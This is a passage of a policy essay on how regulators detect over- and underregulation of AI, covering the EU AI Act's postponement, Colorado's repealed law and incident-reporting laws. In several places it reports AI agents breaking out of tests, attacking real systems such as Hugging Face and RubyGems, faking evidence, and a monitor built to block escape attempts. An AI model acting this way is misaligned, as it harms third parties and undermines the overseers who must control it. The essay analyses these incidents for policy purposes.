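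BTW Media warns against dividing the incidents by the runs to get a failure rate, because the runs involved different models, tests and settings. In Anthropic's own review, the three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it counted a broader range of actions. Neither figure indicates how often the model would do harm in ordinary use.

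Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used Claude for spying, fraud and other purposes, and states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones the company has identified. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that Anthropic had used automated detectors and human investigators to identify a Chinese hacking operation. But attackers who avoided detection are missing from its reports, as is anyone who used a downloaded model on their own computer, where no developer could see what they were doing.

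According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst.

Independent searches would also let researchers estimate how many incidents everyone has missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same records separately and each finds 20 incidents, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all the incidents, which would make 40 in total. Together the teams found 30, so about ten remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to find. Two teams that used the same AI model to read the records could easily miss the same incidents.

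### Early warnings or slipping detection

An optimist could point out that every known failure in the table was discovered before it did large-scale, irreparable damage. The signs at OpenAI were plain enough for staff to see within weeks, and existing monitors could have caught the attack. After OpenAI disclosed what had happened, a competitor found its own failures within three days.

A pessimist would reply that users caught the flattery in two days, while most of the 2026 failures went unnoticed for months. Two victims of Claude's attacks did not know about them, and OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue. Investigators now need AI to read the evidence, and other AI agents have faked some of it.

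The longer lags are only weak evidence that detection is getting worse, because the failures are so different. Millions of people saw the flattery, whereas the break-ins happened in tests that few people were watching. The growing number of incidents is also hard to interpret. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, but companies have been looking much harder for such behaviour since July.

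The optimist has the better case when failures leave visible signs. The obstacles at OpenAI were mostly missing monitors and poor communication, and a company can fix both. But the record contains almost no evidence about models that try to conceal what they are doing. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four break-ins, and OpenAI's agents seldom tried to hide from people.

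Incidents that begin after these changes will be a better test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If these measures work, staff should learn of a new break-in within minutes or hours. If someone discovers in 2027 that agents broke out in late 2026 while the monitors were running, the pessimist will have much stronger evidence.

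## Which mistakes lawmakers hear about

People may notice a mistake and trace it to a law, but the law will stand until somebody presses the legislature to change it. Similarly, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the tests continued.

### Who has a reason to complain

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson concluded that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, even if the large group has more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule costs five AI companies $100 million a year each, and saves 50 million people $20 a year each by preventing fraud. The rule saves twice as much as it costs. But each company would gain by spending $10 million to fight the rule if that defeated it, while few people would give up an afternoon to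 defend it for $20, especially as they would get the money whether or not they helped. Legislators would therefore hear from the five companies and almost nobody else.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. The AI examples in the table are new.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name for it | Example from AI |
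|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | AI companies must pay publishers for training data |
| Many | A few | Client politics | A costly licence that keeps out new competitors |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Developers must monitor their internal tests |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Taxes pay for free AI courses |

Most safety rules for AI developers fit what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, in which the people a rule burdens are organised and the people it benefits are not. He thought such rules pass when somebody takes up the public's cause, often after a scandal, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

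Client politics can also lead to overregulation. A writer for the Cato Institute warns that large companies often support regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. If so, the industry's richest lobbyists could defend rules that go too far.

Critics of regulation are right that patients who miss out on a banned chatbot seldom complain. These patients are even harder to organise than Olson's large groups, because they don't know what they have lost. But the company that wanted to sell the chatbot knows it has lost sales, and its complaints partly represent the patients' interests. Legislators therefore hear more about overregulation than the critics suggest, although what they hear is distorted because the company counts its lost profits and not the patients' health. They also hear nothing from companies that were never founded because a restriction discouraged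 the would-be founders.

### How Europe postponed its AI rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The most demanding ones cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems must check their data, document how the system works, provide for human oversight and assess the system before selling it. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

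Companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow by then. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Governments and companies began asking for a delay before the second deadline had passed. Poland suggested a pause in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In July, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral asked for a two-year pause. They wrote that the EU's complex rules put "Europe's AI ambitions at risk", according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*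 (2025). In February, US Vice President JD Vance had already attacked the rules as excessive.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, at first kept to its timetable, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed a postponement. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and national governments approved it on 29 June. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started.

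| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No such rule | 2 December 2026 |

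The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards or similar guidance were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the national governments chose the fixed dates instead, so the rules can't start sooner even if the standards are ready. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that CCIA Europe had asked for these fixed dates. CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

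### What evidence the Commission had

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" because most of the Act did not yet apply. Commission officials surveyed companies that had promised to follow some of the rules early, and used the 44 responses to estimate that starting the high-risk rules without standards would cost companies an extra €68–204 million a year.

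The calculation starts with a 2021 estimate that complying with the high-risk rules would cost €100–500 million a year, plus €100 million for checks. The Commission then assumed that a lack of standards would raise these costs by 34 per cent. In the survey, 20 per cent of respondents expected an increase of more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent, and 40 per cent gave no figure. Counting the first group at 80 per cent and the next two at the middle of their ranges gives an average of 34 per cent only if everyone who gave no figure is counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57 per cent and the extra cost to €113–340 million. The exact percentages also imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question.

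The Commission may therefore have understated the cost, at least by its own method. It accepted that postponement could delay the protection of people's rights, but judged this proportionate without estimating how many people a faulty hiring or credit system might harm in the meantime. Niestadt notes that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, and that its consultations were quite brief.

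Businesses were the main group asking for more time. Consumer groups, some standards bodies and members of the public opposed a delay, partly because it might discourage companies from investing in compliance. Smaller companies asked mostly for guidance and simpler procedures, and less often for changes to the law.

Campaign groups see the revision as the technology industry's work. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with what technology companies had lobbied for. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight major changes it analyses closely match the companies' positions. The eight include changes to privacy law as well as the AI Act.

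A match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, since the standards really were late. The companies also lost some arguments. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring developers to register a system in a public database if they decide it is not high-risk. Consumer and rights groups objected, and the final law keeps the requirement in a simpler form. Telecoms companies asked for the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were ready, but they did not get this.

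### Feedback or pressure

The high-risk rules had produced no results yet, so the executives could only predict harm from them. The prediction may be right, but companies have reason to complain about good rules as well as bad ones. Suppose half of all proposed rules are overregulation errors, and companies complain about 95 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the worthwhile ones. A complaint then raises the probability that a rule is a mistake only from 50 to 51 per cent.

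The missing standards are much better evidence, because anyone could check whether the standards bodies had published them. Complaints about the duty to train staff in using AI are also much better evidence, because the duty had applied since February 2025 and companies had tried to follow it, found it unclear and told the Commission. In the Commission's survey, 54 per cent of respondents said uncertainty about this duty had already led them to spend extra money. The final law softens the duty, so that companies must support their staff's learning but needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

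The EU therefore had good evidence that it wasn't ready to apply the high-risk rules, but hardly any about whether the rules would do more harm than good. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, is just as dissatisfied with the revision as the campaigners. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. If Raposo is right about the rules, a year of intense lobbying by some of Europe's largest companies has failed to correct an overregulation error.

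The postponement could also be an underregulation error, and few people would be able to notice. The new law lets companies keep selling a high-risk system that reached the market before the rules start, as long as they don't significantly change its design. A company that launches faulty hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years. Applicants the software wrongly rejects will probably assume someone else was better qualified. The Commission doesn't plan to evaluate the Act until 2029.

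### A Colorado law that never took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed what supporters billed as America's first comprehensive AI law. It was meant to protect people from discrimination when companies use AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The governor, Jared Polis, worried that it would deter a valuable industry. According to the Cato Institute, dozens of small businesses and startups in the state told him and the legislature that they shared this concern.

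The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to 30 June, and critics challenged it in federal court, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts. On 14 May, Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups that feared the cost to business. So the public did have organised representatives, as Wilson's theory allows, but those representatives got a weaker law.

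The replacement covers transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. LawFuel adds that enforcement depends on further rules from the state's attorney general, and that a court order had put those rules on hold. By early December 2026, neither the old law nor the new one had taken effect.

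Small companies in Colorado complained about the law, though Olson's theory might suggest that they would leave that to large ones. The small companies already existed, knew about the law and could guess what it would cost them. People who might have started a company later, or bought its products, had no such knowledge.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to wider worries about overregulation and mentions the EU's postponement and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. If governments copy one another's retreats, the number of retreats is a poor guide to whether the rules were bad. Neither Colorado's repealed law nor the EU's postponed rules had taken effect, so the two retreats don't show how the rules would have worked in practice.

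### What followed visible failures

The EU's revision also shows how quickly legislators can act on a harm that people can see. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. National governments added a ban in March 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. The victims, mostly women, could recognise themselves in the pictures, and few companies wanted to defend the apps publicly. The ban is also fairly precise, since the maker of a general image generator breaks it only if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards.

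The response to the break-in at Hugging Face has been less direct. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit lets a state respond without waiting for a new law, and it may force a company to disclose documents that legislators would not otherwise see. But the case could take years, and it concerns only one developer.

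Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban has become law. The September bill is far too broad as a response to the break-in alone, since OpenAI already had monitors that could probably have caught the attack if it had run them. The bill's supporters can answer that the break-in was a sign of a larger danger, which they want to prevent.

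The clearest slowdown came from a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had led to the decision. If so, people who can see a danger developing don't always need a disaster before they act. Amodei can see how Anthropic's unreleased models behave, whereas legislators usually can't. But the delay may have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes.

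### Whether disasters lead to good rules

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, examines how Congress responds to disasters. Birkland uses the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at roughly the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem and gives people who already wanted change a chance to demand it.

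Oil spills are the best example of a useful response. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for about 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Television showed dying birds and blackened beaches, and the companies could hardly deny the harm. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made companies liable for more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls, as they still do.

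Other disasters led to less prevention. Birkland found that engineers and seismologists pressed for safer buildings after earthquakes, but no comparable group of experts pressed for prevention after hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no obvious injuries, so supporters of nuclear power could say that the safety systems had worked, while opponents said that the country had narrowly escaped a disaster.

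The Hugging Face break-in resembles Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez. It did little lasting, visible damage, so people can draw opposite lessons from it. But AI has an organised group of experts, including METR, who had proposals ready before the break-in. On Birkland's account, this makes a well-aimed response more likely, though the experts disagree about what the rules should be.

A disaster can also lead to a rule against the wrong danger. In later work on aviation security, Birkland discussed TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in July 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, and within months a presidential commission had recommended tighter security measures and Congress had passed some into law. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour had probably exploded in a tank. The security measures might have been worthwhile anyway, but the effort did not last, and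 much of the work was unfinished when hijackers attacked in September 2001.

Investigators of AI incidents also change their minds, as Anthropic did about whether its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. If a legislature had acted immediately on the first explanation, it might have required clearer labels on test environments, which would have made little difference to Mythos 5. But attention fades while lawmakers wait for a full explanation.

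Opinion surveys show plenty of support for regulation even without a disaster. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58 per cent of American adults and 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

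Yet the EU postponed its strictest rules and Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one. Olson's theory helps explain the gap, at least in Colorado. It takes a few seconds to tell a pollster that AI needs rules, but much longer to follow a bill through a legislature, and a company can pay someone to do that full time. The surveys don't show how many people would change their vote over AI, or which rules they would accept. Both surveys were done too early to show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind.

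### Will rules overshoot?

The economist Tyler Cowen expects legislators to regulate AI too much eventually. He thinks much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive, so a period of light regulation now does little harm. Cowen wrote in October 2026 that overregulation will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) points out that his post gave no data and didn't explain how to tell whether there is too little oversight today. Even if Cowen is right about the distant future, later rules won't undo an irreversible harm that happens while regulation is light.

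A writer for the Cato Institute argues from history that people nearly always fear a promising technology, and that the benefits have dwarfed the harm in every case. A list of technologies that people still call promising can't show how often fear was justified, because it leaves out those that turned out badly, such as asbestos, which was once considered promising too.

A better argument for expecting overshoot is that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests changing them. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser attribute this to the difficulty of reaching agreement and to institutions' preference for stability. The EU and Colorado did change their rules, but before companies had to follow them. Once a large company has paid to comply with a rule, it benefits if the rule keeps out new competitors, and it may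 stop asking for repeal. The easiest time to remove a bad rule may therefore be before it takes effect, when there is least evidence about whether it is bad.

People who expect industry to drown out warnings can point to the same events. Broad duties meant to prevent harm were weakened in Brussels and Denver in 2026, before anyone could see their benefits. But the ban on nudification apps shows that industry doesn't always win. The two predictions are compatible, since legislators may weaken general precautions in advance and then add a narrow ban after each visible harm. The result would be too many bans aimed at past problems and too few rules for the next one.

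Patients who miss a cure cannot lobby for themselves, and neither can people who will be injured by a hidden fault. A company that wants to sell the cure has the money and motive to speak for the patients. Future victims of the fault depend mostly on consumer groups and safety researchers, who have much less money. Researchers often need the developer's permission to see the evidence, and sometimes to publish what they find.

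## Rules designed to reveal their own mistakes

Collingridge recommended decisions whose errors are easy to monitor, and legislators can write some of that monitoring into the law. A law can require developers to hand over evidence that researchers would otherwise need permission to see. It can also require legislators to review a rule even if nobody has complained about it.

### Duties to report incidents

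An incident-reporting law can reveal an underregulation error by requiring companies to tell officials about harm and dangerous faults they might otherwise keep to themselves. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

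According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed that September with SB 53, and New York in December with the RAISE Act. The law firm Freshfields explains that the EU has two reporting duties, one for the most powerful models and one for high-risk systems such as hiring software. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for companies, gives the deadlines for high-risk systems.

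| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, powerful models | "Serious incidents" | The European AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
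| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most severe cases | Planned for August 2026, before the EU postponed its main high-risk rules |

OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face to the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that the text of the EU's law may not have required this report, so it may not be the success for the law that it appears to be.

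The Act distinguishes a *model*, essentially the set of numbers, or "weights", that training produces, from a *system*, a product that uses the model. Legislators wrote the Act for systems and added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared, but never adapted the definition of a serious incident. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. That list makes sense for hiring software or a medical device, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects.

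The Commission's guidelines fill this gap by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, which leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI thinks its involvement was the clearer reason for a report. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything.

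In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the duty to report is part of the reason. One report and one omission are too few to judge the law by. OpenAI had also announced the Hugging Face attack publicly, so its report of that attack is weak evidence that the duty makes companies disclose what they would rather hide.

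The same attack fell outside California's law, SB 53. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". LawAI, which has proposed amendments to the law, explains why. The theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Other catastrophic harm counts only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and the developer makes that judgement. With these thresholds, the state will learn of disasters but not of most incidents that could warn of them.

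Starting with a narrow list was reasonable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended beginning with a tightly defined set of harms, because officials who receive too many reports may overlook the important ones. It also recommended reviewing the list often and suggested letting agencies extend it. California followed the advice to start narrow, but its emergency office can't add a category without new legislation.

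LawAI wants developers to report every autonomous cyberattack and every escape from their controls, even if no harm results. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants a stronger law, although it opposed SB 53 a year earlier. An executive order now directs state officials to recommend amendments, including a new definition of a critical safety incident.

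Even a broad reporting duty would not make a company find faults sooner. The EU's 15-day reporting limit for high-risk systems starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so a limit like this would not have revealed it before then. LawAI therefore proposes that developers also be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

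Other industries have reported incidents for decades, with mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that reporting systems can prevent costly accidents and recalls, but also evidence that many people don't report even when they are required to, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works best when the people who must report also want the problem solved, or have some protection if they report it. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. LawAI suggests similar protection for AI developers, though a developer that caused an accident through carelessness shouldn't be able to escape all penalties by reporting it.

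### Measuring harm independently

A company that searches carefully for incidents can look more dangerous than one that never searches. In November, *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) proposed a standardised, independently verified system for tracking harm from AI. If every company had to count the same things and outsiders checked the counts, officials could compare results between companies and from year to year.

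Such a system could go wrong because a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes in Issues in Science and Technology. A company that wants fewer confirmed incidents can fix its faults, but it can also keep fewer records for the verifiers to search. Independent checking only partly solves this problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

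Even a perfect count of harm would reveal only underregulation. Suppose, as before, that the Illinois ban protects fifty people from a dangerous chatbot and deprives a thousand of a helpful one. If officials never count the thousand, a more accurate count of the fifty will make the ban look wiser than it is.

### Rules that expire, wait or face review

Legislators need other tools to find harm caused by the rules themselves, and *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) describes three. Dickinson and Frazier, both legal scholars, worry more about hasty AI laws than late ones, because once companies adapt to a law, it tends to survive even if it was badly designed.

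A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If Illinois had written its ban to last three years, patients could regain access to their chatbot in 2028 even if they had never noticed losing it. The clause would not make the lost benefit easier to notice, but it would prevent the ban from continuing just because nobody had noticed the loss.

A good ban could lapse just as easily. In 2028, legislators might find no recent deaths linked to therapy chatbots in Illinois, but they could not tell from this whether the ban had worked or had never been necessary. If they let a good ban lapse, they would underregulate while trying to correct overregulation that did not exist.

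A *sunrise clause* delays a rule until certain conditions exist, such as an agency with enough experts to enforce it. The Commission proposed something similar when it tried to tie the EU's high-risk rules to the arrival of technical standards. Such a clause helps expose a rule that nobody is ready to apply. It can't show whether the rule would do more harm than good, because the rule hasn't taken effect. It also gives the rule's opponents a reason to slow the preparations.

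The most direct tool is a mandatory review, in which the law itself requires a study of its effects. Dickinson and Frazier want the law to specify in advance who will do the study, what they will measure and which findings should lead to revision or repeal. Planning ahead also improves the measurement. Economists could study Italy's ChatGPT ban because GitHub already had records of programmers' earlier work, but to study a ban on AI therapy, a state would need to start counting untreated patients before the ban began. Few governments have such a plan. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a forum post, notes that there is no standard measure of whether an AI law reduces harm, and that most international indices of AI governance just count laws and strategies.

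The United States has required environmental reviews for decades without learning whether they are an overregulation error. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Dickinson and Frazier quote the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, as finding that "little information exists on the costs and benefits" of these studies. They put the cost of an average environmental impact statement at $250,000 to $2 million. This doesn't prove that the reviews are an error, since their benefits are as poorly known as their costs.

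Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislatures will use any of these tools properly. Legislators would have to pay for evaluators and later defend changes that look like backtracking, while voters reward visible action. A badly designed review can also become a formality. Dickinson and Frazier's case for the clauses is plausible but untested, since they give no evidence that laws with such clauses turn out better than laws without them.

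### Supervised trials

A *regulatory sandbox* lets selected companies try a product on real customers, under supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules. In principle, it can reveal both too much and too little regulation. The government can test a few products it would otherwise block, and stop quickly if they prove harmful.

Most of the evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox in 2016 and reported a year later that about 90 per cent of the firms that had completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to firms that had not entered.

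These results suggest that sandboxes help the companies in them. They don't show that customers were better off, or that the regulator discovered any mistaken rules. The 90 per cent figure could mean that the regulator chose good firms, or that the tests were too lenient to screen out bad ones.

Small trials are also far more likely to reveal a common benefit than a rare harm. Suppose Illinois let 250 depressed patients use a therapy chatbot for six months while another 250 waited. If 150 of the users recovered and only 100 of those waiting did, the state would have good evidence that its ban was depriving people of a useful treatment. But if the chatbot also led one user in a thousand to attempt suicide each year, the chance of even one such attempt during the trial would be about 12 per cent. A government that relied only on sandboxes would therefore probably permit too much.

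### Leaving it to the courts

Since Dickinson and Frazier expect legislatures to neglect these tools, they would leave most problems with AI to the courts. Judges already have principles for negligence, defamation and defective products, and can apply them to a chatbot without predicting what chatbots will do in five years. A lawsuit can also reveal facts about a failure that no legislator could have anticipated. LawAI has published a related argument for making developers pay for harm even when they took care. An advantage of this rule is that nobody needs to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because the damages depend on the harm that occurs.

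The weakness of this strategy is that a court can act only after a victim has noticed the harm and traced it to somebody. A user whose chatbot slowly deepens their depression may never do that. Damages also can't undo a catastrophe, and a company can't pay out more than it has.

Lawsuits can also cause unseen losses, because a company that abandons a useful product for fear of being sued leaves no more trace than one that abandons it because of a ban. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary laws for risks that are truly new and affect whole systems. But someone has to recognise such a risk before it does serious harm, and courts are badly placed to do that.

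### Regulating to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues take the opposite view and treat missing evidence as a reason to regulate. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. They accept that missing evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a labeling requirement, because labels provide the missing information.

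"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 goals for regulation that produces evidence about AI's risks, including registering powerful models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It compared six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments. The California report also recommends policies that generate evidence. It cites an index on which major developers scored an average of 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society.

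Casper and colleagues write that process rules often have no substantial downside, but environmental review should make them less confident. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to collect evidence before they decide on a project, though it does not forbid projects, and there is still no evidence on whether this is worthwhile. Dickinson and Frazier add that if a government demands audits and technical documents without hiring people who can evaluate them, it gets paperwork and only the appearance of oversight.

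Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do many of the things on the list. This is convincing for registration and incident reports, which don't delay anyone's work. It is less convincing for a long assessment that a developer must finish before releasing a model, because that can delay a product as effectively as a ban.

### Preparing now and deciding later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well. Governments would collect reports, protect whistleblowers and test models. They would also hire more experts than they currently need, because a competent agency takes years to build.

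They also want agencies to be able to update a law's definitions. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to update its definition.

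Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on such preparations. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless is still justified if it might help with the most important invention in history. Bastiat would have objected that this ignores what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money.

They recognise that officials may look for excuses to use new powers, so they say elected politicians must supervise the agencies. Most of the powers they propose are also hard to abuse. A more serious problem is that the strategy depends on a warning. If the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible loss, even a well-prepared government will act too late.

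Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that when a technology might cause a catastrophe and nobody can calculate the probability, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson concludes that they should regulate AI now. Winter and Bullock reply to such arguments that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. If so, the worst outcome could be terrible whether governments regulate now or wait, and Tokson's rule no longer gives a clear answer. This objection doesn't justify waiting for warnings that may not come. Preparing now and deciding later makes most sense for dangers that are likely to cause small, visible failures first, and then only if the failures get reported.

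### What reporting itself costs

Reporting rules come closer than bans or licences to avoiding the choice between too much regulation and too little. They take no product off the market, and a legislature can repeal them with little left to undo. Winter and Bullock describe a federal proposal, since abandoned, that would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

Some systems are more burdensome. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a US scheme for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far greater. *AI Regulation*, a paper from Stanford, argues that disclosure rules may be ineffective, burden some companies disproportionately or even defeat their own purpose.

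A rule defeats its purpose if it discourages companies from looking for faults. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that written records of a danger can be used against them in court. They conclude that the law should make companies keep records. But SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of whatever assessments they choose to make of the risks from using their models internally, so a developer that assesses less has less to report. And if companies that search carefully face lawsuits and bad headlines for what they report, others will learn not to search. Faults would then go undiscovered because of the reporting rule, and that harm is as hard to see as the harm from any ban. A duty to search, with some protection for companies that report what they find, would reduce this risk.

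Like the judge who hears only about released defendants, officials who receive only reports of harm will find many reasons to be stricter and few to be more lenient. A government could collect some of the missing evidence by asking developers to register products they withhold from its market and to name the rule responsible. Companies would exaggerate, so officials would have to check the claims, perhaps by studying countries where the same product went on sale. The register would still omit products nobody had thought of and companies nobody had founded. But legislators deciding whether to renew a rule could compare the list of incidents with a list of products the rule may have kept off the market.
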